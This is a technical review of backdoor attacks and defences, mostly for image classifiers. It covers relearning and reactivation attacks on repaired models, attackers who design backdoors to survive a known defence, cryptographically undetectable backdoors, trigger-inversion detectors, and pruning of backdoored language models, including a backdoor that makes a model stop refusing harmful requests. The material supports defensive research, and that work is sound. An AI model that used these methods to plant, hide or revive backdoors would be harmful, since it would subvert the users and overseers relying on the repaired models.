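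A model can also classify triggered images correctly and still be easy to turn back into a backdoored one. Its labels depend only on its current weights, so checking them doesn't measure how small a change to those weights would revive the backdoor.

Clean accuracy and ASR, the usual measures, can therefore show only that a repair disabled the triggers tested. BackdoorBench also reports robust accuracy, which measures how often the repaired model assigns triggered inputs their correct labels. Testing whether the backdoor can be easily restored requires a separate experiment.

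### How quickly repaired models relearn the backdoor

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took repaired CIFAR-10 models and trained each for five more epochs on 1,000 images. Nearly all the images were clean, but a few carried the trigger and the attacker's label: one for Blended, two for the clean-label attack, five for BadNets and ten for SSBA. They used so few because a clean model also starts to learn the backdoor when given more examples. With ten BadNets images, a clean model's attack success rate already rose significantly.

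Two other models served as comparisons for the repaired ones. One had never had a backdoor. The other came from "exact purification", in which the defender knows the trigger and fine-tunes the backdoored model on triggered images with correct labels. A real defender could not do this, but it shows what a thorough repair would look like.

The table gives the ASR (%) before and after the extra training for ResNet-18 models with 5% of the training data poisoned. FST is an earlier fine-tuning defence by the same group. BTI-DBF reconstructs a substitute for the trigger and trains the model to ignore it.

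| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 4.24 / 100.00 | 0.30 / 54.93 | 0.44 / 82.74 | 0.92 / 97.92 |
| I-BAU | 1.61 / 100.00 | 5.77 / 100.00 | 1.63 / 93.99 | 2.49 / 99.29 |
| FT-SAM | 2.14 / 100.00 | 2.01 / 78.93 | 4.80 / 72.20 | 3.14 / 97.91 |
| FST | 0.78 / 100.00 | 0.81 / 99.87 | 0.63 / 85.53 | 0.41 / 90.36 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.08 / 100.00 | 0.00 / 99.80 | 2.46 / 68.57 | 2.64 / 99.97 |
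| Exact purification | 0.94 / 1.08 | 3.37 / 4.93 | 0.53 / 2.47 | 0.52 / 0.41 |
| Clean model | 0.57 / 0.20 | 0.90 / 8.12 | 0.61 / 1.26 | 0.81 / 1.33 |

All five models relearned the backdoor after the defences had disabled the trigger. For Blended, a single poisoned image among 1,000 raised the ASR after ANP from 0.30% to 54.93%. The clean model learned little from the same images, so the repaired models must have kept something that made relearning easier. Min and colleagues even gave ANP an advantage that a defender would lack, by trying several pruning thresholds and reporting the best result.

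The backdoor did not always come back. When the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training data, the attack success rate (ASR) of Blended after ANP rose only from 0.29% to 0.82%. On ResNet-50, a deeper network, the ASR of BadNets after I-BAU rose from 1.23% to 17.94%, compared with 100% on ResNet-18.

Relearning is more useful as a test of what remains in the weights than as a model of a likely attack. Someone who can retrain the repaired model could plant a new backdoor with more poisoned images. The more realistic danger is that a user fine-tunes the repaired model on new data that happens to contain a few poisoned examples. Backdoors have also returned quickly in language and vision–language models. Fu and Gao (2026) needed five poisoned samples to restore them in language models in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, and *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked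 Directions* (2026) reports a high ASR in a vision–language model after 50.

### Moving further from the backdoored model

To find out why exact purification lasted and the other repairs did not, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of the backdoored model it came from:

θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ_backdoored + t · θ_repaired

The mixture is the repaired model at t = 1 and the backdoored model at t = 0. For the ordinary defences, the ASR had typically risen by more than 20 points once the backdoored model made up over half of the mixture. After exact purification, it stayed low until the backdoored model's share exceeded 80%. Min and colleagues concluded that ordinary repairs stop too soon, at weights where the ASR is low but which are still close to weights where the backdoor works, so a little training can restore it.

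Their remedy, path-aware minimisation (PAM), continues to push the model away. The defender first uses BTI-DBF to make images with a substitute trigger, gives them their correct labels and adds them to the clean set. At each training step, the defender moves temporarily back towards the backdoored model:

θ_temporary = θ + ρ · (θ_backdoored − θ) / ‖θ_backdoored − θ‖₂

The defender computes the gradient at θ_temporary and uses it to update θ. If the two models are a distance of 5 apart and ρ = 0.5, the temporary point lies a tenth of the way from the repaired model back to the backdoored one. The backdoor is stronger there, so the substitute triggers still cause errors that training can correct, even after the repaired model's ASR is low. FT-SAM also computes gradients at temporarily altered weights, but it shifts them in the direction that most increases the loss on clean images.

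In the ResNet-18 tests above, PAM left an average ASR of 2.24%, which rose to only 4.55% after relearning. Clean accuracy fell from 94.57% to 92.68%. On Tiny ImageNet, the average ASR rose from 1.56% to 7.48%, and the ASR for SSBA reached 14.26%. According to the paper's text, the average after relearning stayed below 4.5% on all three datasets, but its tables do not support this.

PAM's benefit does seem to come from moving towards the backdoored model. When Min and colleagues combined BTI-DBF's substitute triggers with ordinary sharpness-aware minimisation instead, BadNets' attack success rate returned to 100% after relearning, compared with 3.90% for PAM.

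How well the backdoor stays removed depends heavily on the size of the move, ρ. For the Blended attack, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the ASR after relearning from 33.29% to 0.30% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, Min and colleagues used 0.5 for two attacks and 0.9 for the other two. They suggest choosing ρ to keep clean accuracy above a set level, such as 92%, because a defender who doesn't know the attack can't match ρ to it.

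### A second test of relearning

PAM did much worse in Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, a paper by a different group from the one behind FT-SAM. They were testing a rival method of their own, BI-BAU, and used ten attacks on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. BI-BAU searches for changes to clean images that act like the backdoor but leave the content recognisable, and trains the model to classify the changed images correctly. The averages, in per cent, were:

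| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.32 | 97.00 | – |
| ANP | 86.34 | 17.07 | 51.35 |
| RNP | 84.59 | 27.22 | 52.98 |
| SAU | 84.42 | 10.83 | 77.73 |
| PAM | 83.14 | 12.86 | 45.18 |
| BI-BAU, target class unknown | 84.18 | 3.91 | 12.48 |
| Fine-tuning with the real trigger | 87.35 | 0.44 | 10.04 |

The attack success rate (ASR) after repair poorly predicts the ASR after relearning. SAU had a much lower ASR than RNP after repair but a much higher one after relearning, so a defender who chose the method with the lower post-repair ASR would have had the less durable repair.

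The choice of attacks probably explains part of PAM's poor performance. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues included several attacks whose backdoor features overlap with those of the clean task. PAM relies on BTI-DBF to reconstruct triggers, and they argue that BTI-DBF does this badly for such attacks.

But the two papers also disagree about BadNets, the simplest attack. After relearning, PAM's ASR was 58.10% in the newer test and 3.90% in Min and colleagues' test, while ANP's was 3.60% in the newer test and 100% in theirs. A harsher relearning procedure cannot explain this, since it should have raised the ASR of both methods. ANP's results may differ because the experimenters pruned different amounts. Clean accuracy fell by 3.75 points in the newer test and by only 0.29 points in the older one, so ANP may have removed more of the backdoor in the newer test, along with more of the rest of the network.

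Even when the defender knew the trigger and fine-tuned on real triggered images, the backdoor could return. For an attack that uses faint reflections, this fine-tuning cut the ASR to 2.60%, but relearning raised it to 70.80%. Some backdoors may be easy to relearn whatever the defender does, and a high ASR after relearning is hard to interpret without a clean model given the same extra training for comparison.

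### Changing the trigger instead of the model

An attacker often cannot retrain a model that someone else has repaired, but can choose what to show it. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, therefore left the repaired models alone and looked for small changes to the original trigger that would make it work again. (Their first author also led the work on FT-SAM.)

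They began by measuring how much of the backdoor was still present inside each model. Their measure, the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC), takes three steps:

1. In each layer of the backdoored model, find the channels whose activations change most when the trigger is added to an image.
2. Run triggered images through the backdoored model, the repaired model and a clean model, and calculate how similar the activations of those channels are between models.
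3. Rescale the similarity so that the clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1, and average over the layers.

If S stands for similarity to the backdoored model, the score for one layer is

(S_repaired − S_clean) / (S_backdoored − S_clean)

If a layer's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.8 for the repaired model, 0.4 for the clean model and 1 for the backdoored model itself, the layer scores (0.8 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.67.

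Repaired models often had a high BEC even when their ASR was close to zero. BEC was lower for SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU, and notably high for FST. Zhu, Liang and Wu take the high values as evidence that the backdoors were still present but dormant. However, a repaired model starts as a copy of the backdoored one, while a clean model from a separate training run may use the same channels for unrelated features. The repaired model could therefore resemble the backdoored model more closely than the clean model does, even if the backdoor had been permanently disabled.

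The altered triggers are a more direct test. Zhu, Liang and Wu allowed each pixel to change by at most 5% of its range and used the same change on every image. They searched for it in two ways, once with full access to the repaired model's weights and once using only the model's outputs. The table shows average ASRs over seven attacks, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network:

| Model | Original trigger | Altered, with access to weights | Altered, outputs only |
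|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 29.04 | 97.16 | 54.04 |
| I-BAU | 6.80 | 84.77 | 60.29 |
| FT-SAM | 4.35 | 95.97 | 75.10 |
| SAU | 2.09 | 91.48 | 43.23 |
| FST | 2.40 | 96.49 | 55.27 |
| Clean model | not reported | 85.00 | 56.98 |

The last row weakens the case considerably, because the same search made a clean model, which has no backdoor to reactivate, choose the target class for 85% of images. When the search had access only to outputs, the altered triggers worked less often on the models repaired by NAD, SAU and FST than on clean models. Much of the effect on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from ordinary adversarial perturbation, the same problem Wang and Zhao raised about backdoors that seem to survive distillation.

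On Tiny ImageNet, the evidence for a remaining backdoor is stronger. When the attacker had access to the weights, the altered triggers worked on 71.04% of images for repaired models and 39.76% for clean ones. When the attacker could see only the outputs, the figures were 40.81% and 14.02%. Models with a higher BEC were also easier to attack in most cases, which suggests that BEC is informative even though its comparison with the clean model is unfair.

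Min and colleagues also looked for small changes to triggered images that revive the backdoor, but to separate the two effects they penalised changes that fooled a model repaired by exact purification. The changes they found raised the average ASR of repaired models by 66.13 points and had little effect on clean models, though the penalty partly guarantees the latter. Still, the changes worked on repaired models only when the image also carried the trigger, which is hard to explain if the backdoor had been completely erased.

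A defender could respond by adding random noise to every incoming image. Zhu, Liang and Wu tried this on a model repaired with FT-SAM. The strongest noise reduced clean accuracy to 70.12%, and the altered trigger still worked on 74.57% of images.

### Attackers who plan for the repair

The attackers in these experiments act after the repair, whereas an adaptive attacker knows the defence in advance and designs the backdoor to withstand it, as Liu and colleagues' attacker did with pruning. Tan and Shokri's *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) showed that an attacker who controls training can make triggered and clean inputs look alike inside the network, which removes a difference that many defences rely on. Xu, Liu and colleagues' *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) found that backdoors hidden in the inputs or activations usually still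 stand out in the weights, where pruning and fine-tuning can counter them. It also found that a backdoor hidden in the weights as well can withstand both kinds of defence.

Making a trigger invisible, or making activations look normal, does not by itself protect a backdoor from methods that alter weights. The attacker has to plan for such methods specifically, and needs control over training to do it in the way Xu and colleagues describe.

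NAD and ANP were also tested against harder attacks, but none was designed to survive the defence it faced. NAD withstood a BadNets trigger in the centre of the image, but moving the trigger does not train the backdoor to survive distillation. ANP removed the input-aware backdoors, but all six attacks in Wu and Wang's main test were older than ANP.

Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues provide a harder test for ANP with two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, whose designers meant them to defeat defences that look for differences between triggered and clean activations. The ASRs, in per cent, were:

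| Method | Adap-Blend, after repair | After relearning | Adap-Patch, after repair | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.90 | – | 88.00 | – |
| ANP | 17.30 | 62.60 | 32.90 | 70.90 |
| SAU | 5.50 | 72.90 | 31.90 | 53.90 |
| PAM | 54.70 | 72.50 | 28.40 | 45.60 |
| BI-BAU, target class unknown | 2.50 | 4.90 | 14.90 | 19.00 |

ANP weakened both backdoors but did not remove either by the stricter standards, and relearning restored most of their strength. It failed against Narcissus, a clean-label attack whose features overlap heavily with those of the target class, leaving an ASR of 97.52%. BI-BAU was much more effective against Adap-Blend, Adap-Patch and Narcissus, but it lowered clean accuracy by about nine points on average across these attacks. All three attacks are older than BI-BAU, so its results, like ANP's, come from attackers who did not know which defence they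 would face.

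## Why a repaired model does not show what the trigger was

A defender who repairs a model usually learns almost nothing about the trigger along the way. After Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), for example, the defender has a list of deleted units and a network that has probably lost its backdoor, but no idea whether the trigger was a yellow square, a faint pattern or a slight warping. The argument that this is bound to happen has four steps:

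1. A repair method returns new weights or a mask over units.
2. The quantity that it optimises contains no variable for the trigger.
3. Many different triggers are compatible with the same change of weights.
4. Nobody can therefore read the trigger's form, or its place in the input, off the result.

The conclusion is right for most pruning, distillation and weight-perturbation methods, but the steps leading to it need some correction.

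### Testing the argument

All three families return only weights or a mask. But the defender normally still has the original model, and the two models together provide more information than the repaired one alone. An image that they classify differently is suspicious, and the defender could search for a small pattern that changes the original model's predictions but not the repaired model's. This search for the trigger would be separate from the repair, and it could find an ordinary adversarial pattern instead.

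Some repair methods have no variable for the trigger. ANP optimises a mask and the perturbations of weights and biases, Fine-Pruning ranks units by activation, and Neural Attention Distillation compares activation maps on clean images, whereas I-BAU, SAU and IMS search for a pattern in the input. A method can still reveal something it has no variable for. ANP has no variable for the target class either, yet the perturbed networks' predictions in Wu and Wang's experiments shifted towards that class.

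Several triggers can fit the same repair. For example, a hypothetical unit has four inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights 2, 2, 1 and 1, and it fires when the weighted sum reaches 3. Five of the six possible pairs of inputs make it fire, all except the two with weight 1. Deleting the unit sets all four weights to zero, whichever pair the attacker used. Even someone who had the original weights could rule out only the pair that does not make it fire. In a convolutional network, the trigger's position is also hard to recover, because a filter applies the same weights everywhere in the image.

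### Neural Cleanse: searching for the trigger itself

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, make the trigger the thing to solve for. Their method looks for a pattern Δ and a pixel mask m, which sets how far the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely):

changed image = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each class t, the defender solves

min over m, Δ of Loss(changed images, t) + λ · Σ m

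The first term pushes clean images into class t, and the second keeps the pattern small. The search adjusts λ so that more than 99% of the images end up in t. The defender then compares the sizes of the patterns:

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the pattern sizes from their median. The defender flags a class if its pattern is unusually small and its index is above 2.

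Suppose a model's ten classes need patterns of 12, 60, 64, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78, 82 and 90 pixels. The median is 71 and the MAD is 7, so the smallest pattern has an index of 59/10.4, or about 5.7, and the defender flags its class. If that class had needed 52 pixels instead of 12, the index would have been about 1.8, and the defender would have missed the backdoor.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. Every backdoored model had an index above 3 and every clean one stayed below 2, although in one face recogniser with 1,283 classes the method also flagged 23 innocent classes. They then compared the recovered patterns with the real triggers:

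| Backdoored model | Size of real trigger | Size of recovered pattern | Same place in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, BadNets | 16 | 12.0 | Yes |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | 16 | 14.7 | Yes |
| YouTube faces, BadNets | 25 | 22.8 | Yes |
| PubFig faces, BadNets | 576 | 171.1 | Yes |
| Faces, Trojan attack with a square | 3,481 | 311.2 | No |
| Faces, Trojan attack with a watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | No |

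For the two Trojan models, the search found patterns about 11 and 6 times smaller than the real triggers, in other parts of the image. With these patterns added, the models still classified nearly all images as the target class. So even a method built to find the trigger can return a different pattern that works just as well.

However, the real and recovered triggers did not work through exactly the same units. In the Trojan model with a square trigger, Wang and colleagues pruned the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most to the recovered pattern. The recovered pattern then worked on only 10.1% of images, but the real trigger still worked on 87.3%, so a defender who tested the repair with the recovered pattern would have wrongly concluded that it had succeeded. In another test, they planted nine identical square triggers in different positions, all with the same target class, and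 one round of search and repair dealt with only one of them. The third step of the argument is therefore safer as the weaker claim that several patterns can set off a backdoor and the weights do not show which one the attacker chose.

### Where the search fails

The formula pastes one fixed pattern onto every image, so it cannot reproduce input-aware triggers, which differ from image to image, and can at best imitate WaNet's warping. Wu and Wang cited the growing use of dynamic and invisible triggers as a reason to repair models without reconstructing the trigger.

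In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested Neural Cleanse and other detectors on CIFAR-10 with three convolutional architectures. They used 20 models for each attack and architecture, so each row below covers 60 models. They used their own corrected version of BTI-DBF, the trigger-reconstruction method that PAM builds on. The BPP attack slightly reduces the number of colours in an image.

| Attack | Flagged by Neural Cleanse | Flagged by BTI-DBF | Flagged by BAN |
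|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean models) | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| BadNets | 56 | 53 | 59 |
| Blended | 59 | 55 | 55 |
| WaNet | 34 | 48 | 59 |
| Input-aware | 0 | 54 | 59 |
| BPP | 9 | 50 | 58 |

Neural Cleanse detected none of the input-aware backdoors but 59 of the 60 Blended ones, even though the Blended trigger covers the whole image. Perhaps the Blended models had learned to respond to part of the pattern, so that a small, opaque piece was enough to activate the backdoor. Detection depends on the size of the smallest pattern that works. With solid white squares on traffic signs, Wang and colleagues could no longer detect the backdoor once the square grew beyond 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 image.

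The comparison between classes can also fail when the search finds the right triggers. When Wang and colleagues planted separate backdoors for more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes, the small patterns were no longer outliers. The method still recovered each trigger, and a person inspecting the patterns could have spotted them.

### BAN: using weight perturbation as a detector

BAN, the last method in the table, turns the drift that Wu and Wang observed into a test for backdoors. It has three steps:

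1. Perturb the weights and biases as ANP does.
2. In the unperturbed network, learn a mask over the features that enter the final layer. The mask keeps the features that are enough for correct classification and leaves out the rest.
3. Run clean images through the perturbed network using only the features that the mask left out. If the predictions pile up in one class, flag the model and name that class as the target.

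The objective for the mask in step 2 is

min over m of Loss(features · m) − Loss(features · (1 − m)) + λ · Σ m

Without the last term, the mask tends to keep everything, which leaves nothing to examine in step 3. Xu and colleagues found and corrected this fault in the original BTI-DBF. With the correction, it detected all 20 Blended models on ResNet-18, up from none. They added the mask to BAN because results from the perturbation alone varied a lot between searches.

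BAN correctly classified 97.2% of all models as clean or backdoored, compared with 60.6% for Neural Cleanse. It does better on warped and input-aware triggers because it doesn't rely on assumptions about what a trigger looks like, but for the same reason its output doesn't describe the trigger. The defender learns that there is a backdoor and which class it targets. This is more than ANP's final mask reveals, but it doesn't help the defender recognise a triggered image.

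### How close the stand-in triggers come

IMS and SAU change images to use in place of triggered ones. Both choose the changes by their effect on predictions, and neither objective rewards resemblance to the attacker's pattern. Each image also gets its own change, even if the real trigger was one fixed square.

Dunnett and colleagues checked how often images changed by IMS were classified as the real target class. In most cases the share was above chance, which is 10% for ten classes, and the ASR after repair was lower where the share was higher. The changes therefore seem to use part of the backdoor. But they could calculate this share only because they knew the target class, which a defender does not. A defender could count which class the changed images are assigned to most often, but that would only give a guess at the target class and would not identify the trigger.

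A recovered trigger can help remove a backdoor even when it differs from the real one. Wang and colleagues retrained a Trojan model whose trigger was a square, using images that carried the recovered pattern and their correct labels. The pattern was in the wrong place and far too small, but the ASR of the real trigger still fell from 99.9% to 3.7%. Retraining on clean images alone cut the ASR to 10.91%, so much of the drop came from the retraining itself. The pattern mattered more for the four BadNets models, where retraining on clean images left the ASR above 93% and adding the recovered pattern brought it below 7%.

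### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Better search methods might seem able to close the gap eventually. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some models they cannot. They distinguish two guarantees:

- **Black-box undetectability**: nobody who can only query the model can efficiently find an input on which it differs from the clean version.
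- **White-box undetectability**: no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with the full weights and the training data.

An attacker can achieve the black-box guarantee for any model by using digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message, but someone who reads the weights may still find the mechanism. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved the white-box guarantee only for two simple kinds of model with random inner weights, one of them a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. Both proofs assume that certain well-studied mathematical problems are too hard to solve in reasonable time.

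The white-box result also means that, for these models, a defender cannot detect a backdoor by comparing the model before and after an efficient repair. If the repair changed backdoored models in a recognisably different way from clean ones, this comparison would reveal the backdoor, which the theorem rules out.

Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, extended the idea to ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. They conjecture that their backdoors are undetectable in practice but do not prove it, and they assume a defender who has no clean model for comparison. They tested 16 combinations of model, dataset and classes, each with one source class and one target class. Pruning stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 5%. The ASR was then still between 44% and 100%, and it was 89% or higher in 12 of the 16 cases. Five examples, in per cent:

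| Model and images | Clean model, same trigger | Backdoored model | Backdoored model after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, blood cells | 19 | 96 | 100 |
| ResNet-18, ships as trucks | 33 | 93 | 93 |
| Vision transformer, blood cells | 0 | 89 | 75 |
| Vision transformer, other blood cells | 25 | 98 | 44 |
| Vision transformer, tissue slides | 96 | 100 | 100 |

The other columns can't be interpreted without the first. In the last row, the trigger fools a clean model almost as often as the backdoored one, so pruning had hardly any backdoor to remove. The first and third rows are much better evidence that a backdoor survived. Clean accuracy fell from 93% to 84% for ResNet-18 on one pair of tissue classes, although Eggen and colleagues describe the loss as minimal.

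Neural Cleanse detected none of the 16 backdoors. This supports the conjecture only weakly, because Eggen and colleagues ran it with its default settings, which look for a pattern that works on images of every class. Wang and colleagues had warned that finding a backdoor limited to certain source classes requires a separate search for each pair of classes. Eggen and colleagues also did not test ANP, BAN or distillation.

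### Backdoors that a defender could learn

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) limits how far these results reach. Cryptographic backdoors rely on an attacker who edits the weights or controls the randomness of training. Kaneko considers an attacker who can act only through the labels of poisoned data, and concludes that a defender with enough examples could learn the rule that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones. The model learned that rule by training on the poisoned data, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot plant it this way either.

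Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one test, an input counted as triggered if the number at a secret position in a sequence was large. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models separated triggered from ordinary inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. When the secret rule involved every position, both sides' models stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

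A defender repairing a downloaded model has no such examples, only a clean set. In another experiment, Kaneko used trigger inversion on the backdoored model to propose inputs, and labelled each by whether the model gave the attacker's response. This worked for triggers made of up to about eight separate strings, but most runs failed with ten. The search was also given the response to look for, which a real defender may not know. The defender obtains a second network that outputs yes or no for each input, which could serve as a filter without providing a readable description of the trigger.

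### Removal without detection

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) called for ways to neutralise backdoors without having to find them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues provide some in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), and compare the idea to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their starting point is an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose that a program adds numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits), but someone has rigged it to give a wrong answer for 47 + 38. Instead of asking for that sum directly, the user picks a random number, say 61, and asks for three others:

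- 47 + 61 = 8
- 38 − 61 = 77
- 8 + 77 = 85

The answer is right, and the program never received the rigged question. If the program were wrong on a random 15% of questions, all three answers would be right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result therefore makes an error very unlikely, but the user never finds out which questions were rigged.

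Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply the same principle to models and define success as canonicalisation, meaning that the result must be essentially the same as a clean model produced without reference to the suspect one. A global method returns a whole clean model, while a local method returns a clean answer for one input at a time, which takes less computation. Neither method needs access to the weights.

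The guarantee requires no assumptions about the backdoor but strong ones about the task. For the global method, the true labels must be close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, such as a shallow decision tree or a rule that depends on only a few inputs. For the local methods, they must be close to a linear or polynomial function. Object recognition from pixels is not known to fit either description, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence for what might work in practice.

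Pruning, distillation and adversarial weight perturbation can also remove a backdoor without first detecting it, but they have no such guarantee. Many repaired models relearn the backdoor after a few poisoned examples, whereas a canonical model would relearn it no faster than a clean one.

### Repairing without knowing

Not knowing the trigger makes an attack harder to trace. A distinctive logo or phrase might link a model to an attacker or to other models from the same source, but a list of deleted channels gives an investigator little useful information. A defender who suspects an attack should therefore keep the original model, since overwriting it destroys the best evidence.

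The defender also has no filter for incoming inputs. Wang and colleagues built one that rejected images that strongly activated the same neurons as the recovered trigger pattern. When they set it to reject 5% of clean images, it missed less than 1.63% of triggered images for the BadNets models, but 4.3% and 28.5% for the two Trojan models. Such a filter would be a useful second defence if the repair were incomplete.

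Repairing a model does not show whether it needed repair, as Nguyen and Tran noted of Fine-Pruning. Xu and colleagues recommend checking for a backdoor before repairing a model, because repair usually reduces its accuracy on clean inputs.

A model may still be worth repairing because repair can work where detection fails. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the 60 input-aware models in Xu and colleagues' tests, while ANP cut the success rate of the input-aware attacks to below 1% in Wu and Wang's. Unnecessary repairs can also have little effect on clean accuracy, which fell by less than one percentage point when Wang and colleagues patched classes that their method had wrongly flagged.

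Repairing every untrusted model is then worthwhile when p · q · H > c, where p is the chance that a model has a backdoor, q the chance that the repair removes it, H the harm that the backdoor would do and c the harm from the lost accuracy. With p = 1% and q = 90%, H has to be more than about 111 times c. A backdoor in a car's sign recogniser could easily meet that condition, while one in an app that sorts holiday photographs probably would not.

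## Whether a backdoor sits in identifiable units

Pruning can disable a backdoor by deleting units that the backdoor needs but that do not themselves produce it. The list of deleted units is therefore not necessarily a record of where in the network the backdoor was. Such a record would be useful because an investigator could check the same units in other models from the same supplier, or search for inputs that activate them.

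### Three senses of localisation

Saying that a backdoor is "in" a unit can mean three things:

- **Correlation**: the unit behaves differently when the trigger is present, or its weights carry a trace of the trigger.
- **Necessity**: deleting the unit stops the backdoor.
- **Implementation**: the unit is part of the computation that turns the trigger into the target class.

The three can differ even in a layer of four units. In this toy layer, each unit outputs 0 or 1, and the target class's score is the weighted sum of the outputs. On images from other classes, the correct class scores 5, so the model predicts the target class only if that class scores above 5.

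| Unit | Output, clean image | Output, triggered image | Weight | Target's score on a triggered image if this unit is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

With all four units, the target class scores 4 on a clean image and 8 on a triggered one, so the backdoor works. Unit A correlates perfectly with the trigger but doesn't affect the score. B and C implement the backdoor, but deleting either one still leaves a score of 6 on a triggered image, which is enough for the backdoor to work. D doesn't respond to the trigger, but deleting it stops the backdoor because B and C only bring the score to 4.

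Deleting dormant units would remove A, B and C. Deleting one unit at a time and measuring the attack success rate (ASR) would identify only D. Both methods remove the backdoor, but they have no unit in common. The order of deletion also affects which unit looks responsible. If B is deleted first, nothing changes, and the backdoor stops when C is deleted next. C then looks responsible, although B contributed equally.

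### Small sets of units in convolutional networks

The best evidence that backdoors are concentrated in a few units comes from small convolutional networks. *BadNets* found neurons that activate only when the trigger is present, which is correlational evidence, and *Fine-Pruning* showed that deleting such channels can stop a backdoor. Wu and Wang stopped the Blended attack by deleting less than 5% of a network's units with Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP).

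The choice of units mattered in their tests, because the setting that deleted the most units left much of the backdoor working. Four other settings nearly eliminated the backdoor, and each deleted a different number of units. More than one choice of units therefore worked, though all four sets may have some units in common.

These experiments therefore support the claim that the backdoor needs a set of units, but not that it needs every unit in the set. Fine-Pruning removed the channels that responded only to triggered inputs one after another, so the last channel removed may seem more important than it was, as C does in the toy layer. Models repaired with ANP often relearned the backdoor far more easily than clean models learned it, so the deleted units did not contain everything that the backdoor used.

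### Entangled units

An entangled unit, such as D, serves both the ordinary task and the backdoor. On a genuine image of the target class, the best rival class might score only 1, so D's four points produce the right answer. Without D, the model would misclassify such images. A method that stops pruning when clean accuracy falls will therefore tend to keep entangled units.

Real networks seem to have many units that serve both the backdoor and the normal task. The work on magnitude-based pruning found filters that contributed to both tasks, and Invertible Masking using Selection (IMS) leaves most channels in both the repaired model and its backdoor-keeping counterpart. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) planted clean-label backdoors in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. Pruning dormant neurons from one layer lowered the ASR by at most 28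 points in six tests and not at all in three. They attributed this to neurons that the backdoor shares with normal features, but they inferred the sharing and did not measure it.

Clean labels don't always have this effect. ANP nearly eliminated one clean-label backdoor, although it failed against another, Narcissus.

### Pruning two kinds of language-model backdoor

Language models learn general skills from huge and varied data, while a backdoor usually comes from a short round of fine-tuning on a narrow task. The skills might therefore depend on many redundant pathways and the backdoor on a small circuit. If so, pruning should destroy the backdoor before it destroys general ability. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

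The comparison covered five pruning strategies. Two removed whole attention heads or MLP layers. The other three removed single weights: the smallest in the model, the smallest in each layer, or a random selection. Each strategy was tested with 10%, 50% and 90% removed. General ability was measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25% and the unpruned models scored about 58%.

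One kind of backdoor made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and another made its answers strongly negative in tone. After 50% pruning, the approximate results in per cent were:

| Backdoor | What was pruned | ASR before | ASR after | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops refusing | Attention heads | 21 | 10 | 43–45 |
| Stops refusing | MLP layers | 21 | 7 | 43–45 |
| Stops refusing | Single weights, whole model | 21 | 2 | 30 |
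| Negative tone | Heads or layers | 46 | 26 | 44 |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis holds for the refusal backdoor when they remove heads or layers, and fails for the sentiment backdoor. At 50% pruning, the difference between the two is one of degree. After losing heads or layers, the models kept 55% to 61% of their general ability, measured by MMLU score above chance. The refusal backdoor kept a third to a half of its strength, and the sentiment backdoor kept 57%. Removing single weights left about 10% of the refusal backdoor's strength and 15% of the models' general ability, so it hardly separated the two.

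At 90%, MMLU accuracy fell to 24%, no better than guessing, while the attack success rate of the sentiment backdoor rose to between 61% and 81%.

Differences between the two tasks could explain some of this. The refusal backdoor counts as working only if the model writes an answer that carries out the harmful request, which a badly damaged model may no longer be able to do. Producing a negative tone is much easier. The judge for tone was also a language model, and it may have classified some broken text as negative. Measuring how often the same pruned models give negative answers without the trigger would help distinguish a surviving backdoor from general damage.

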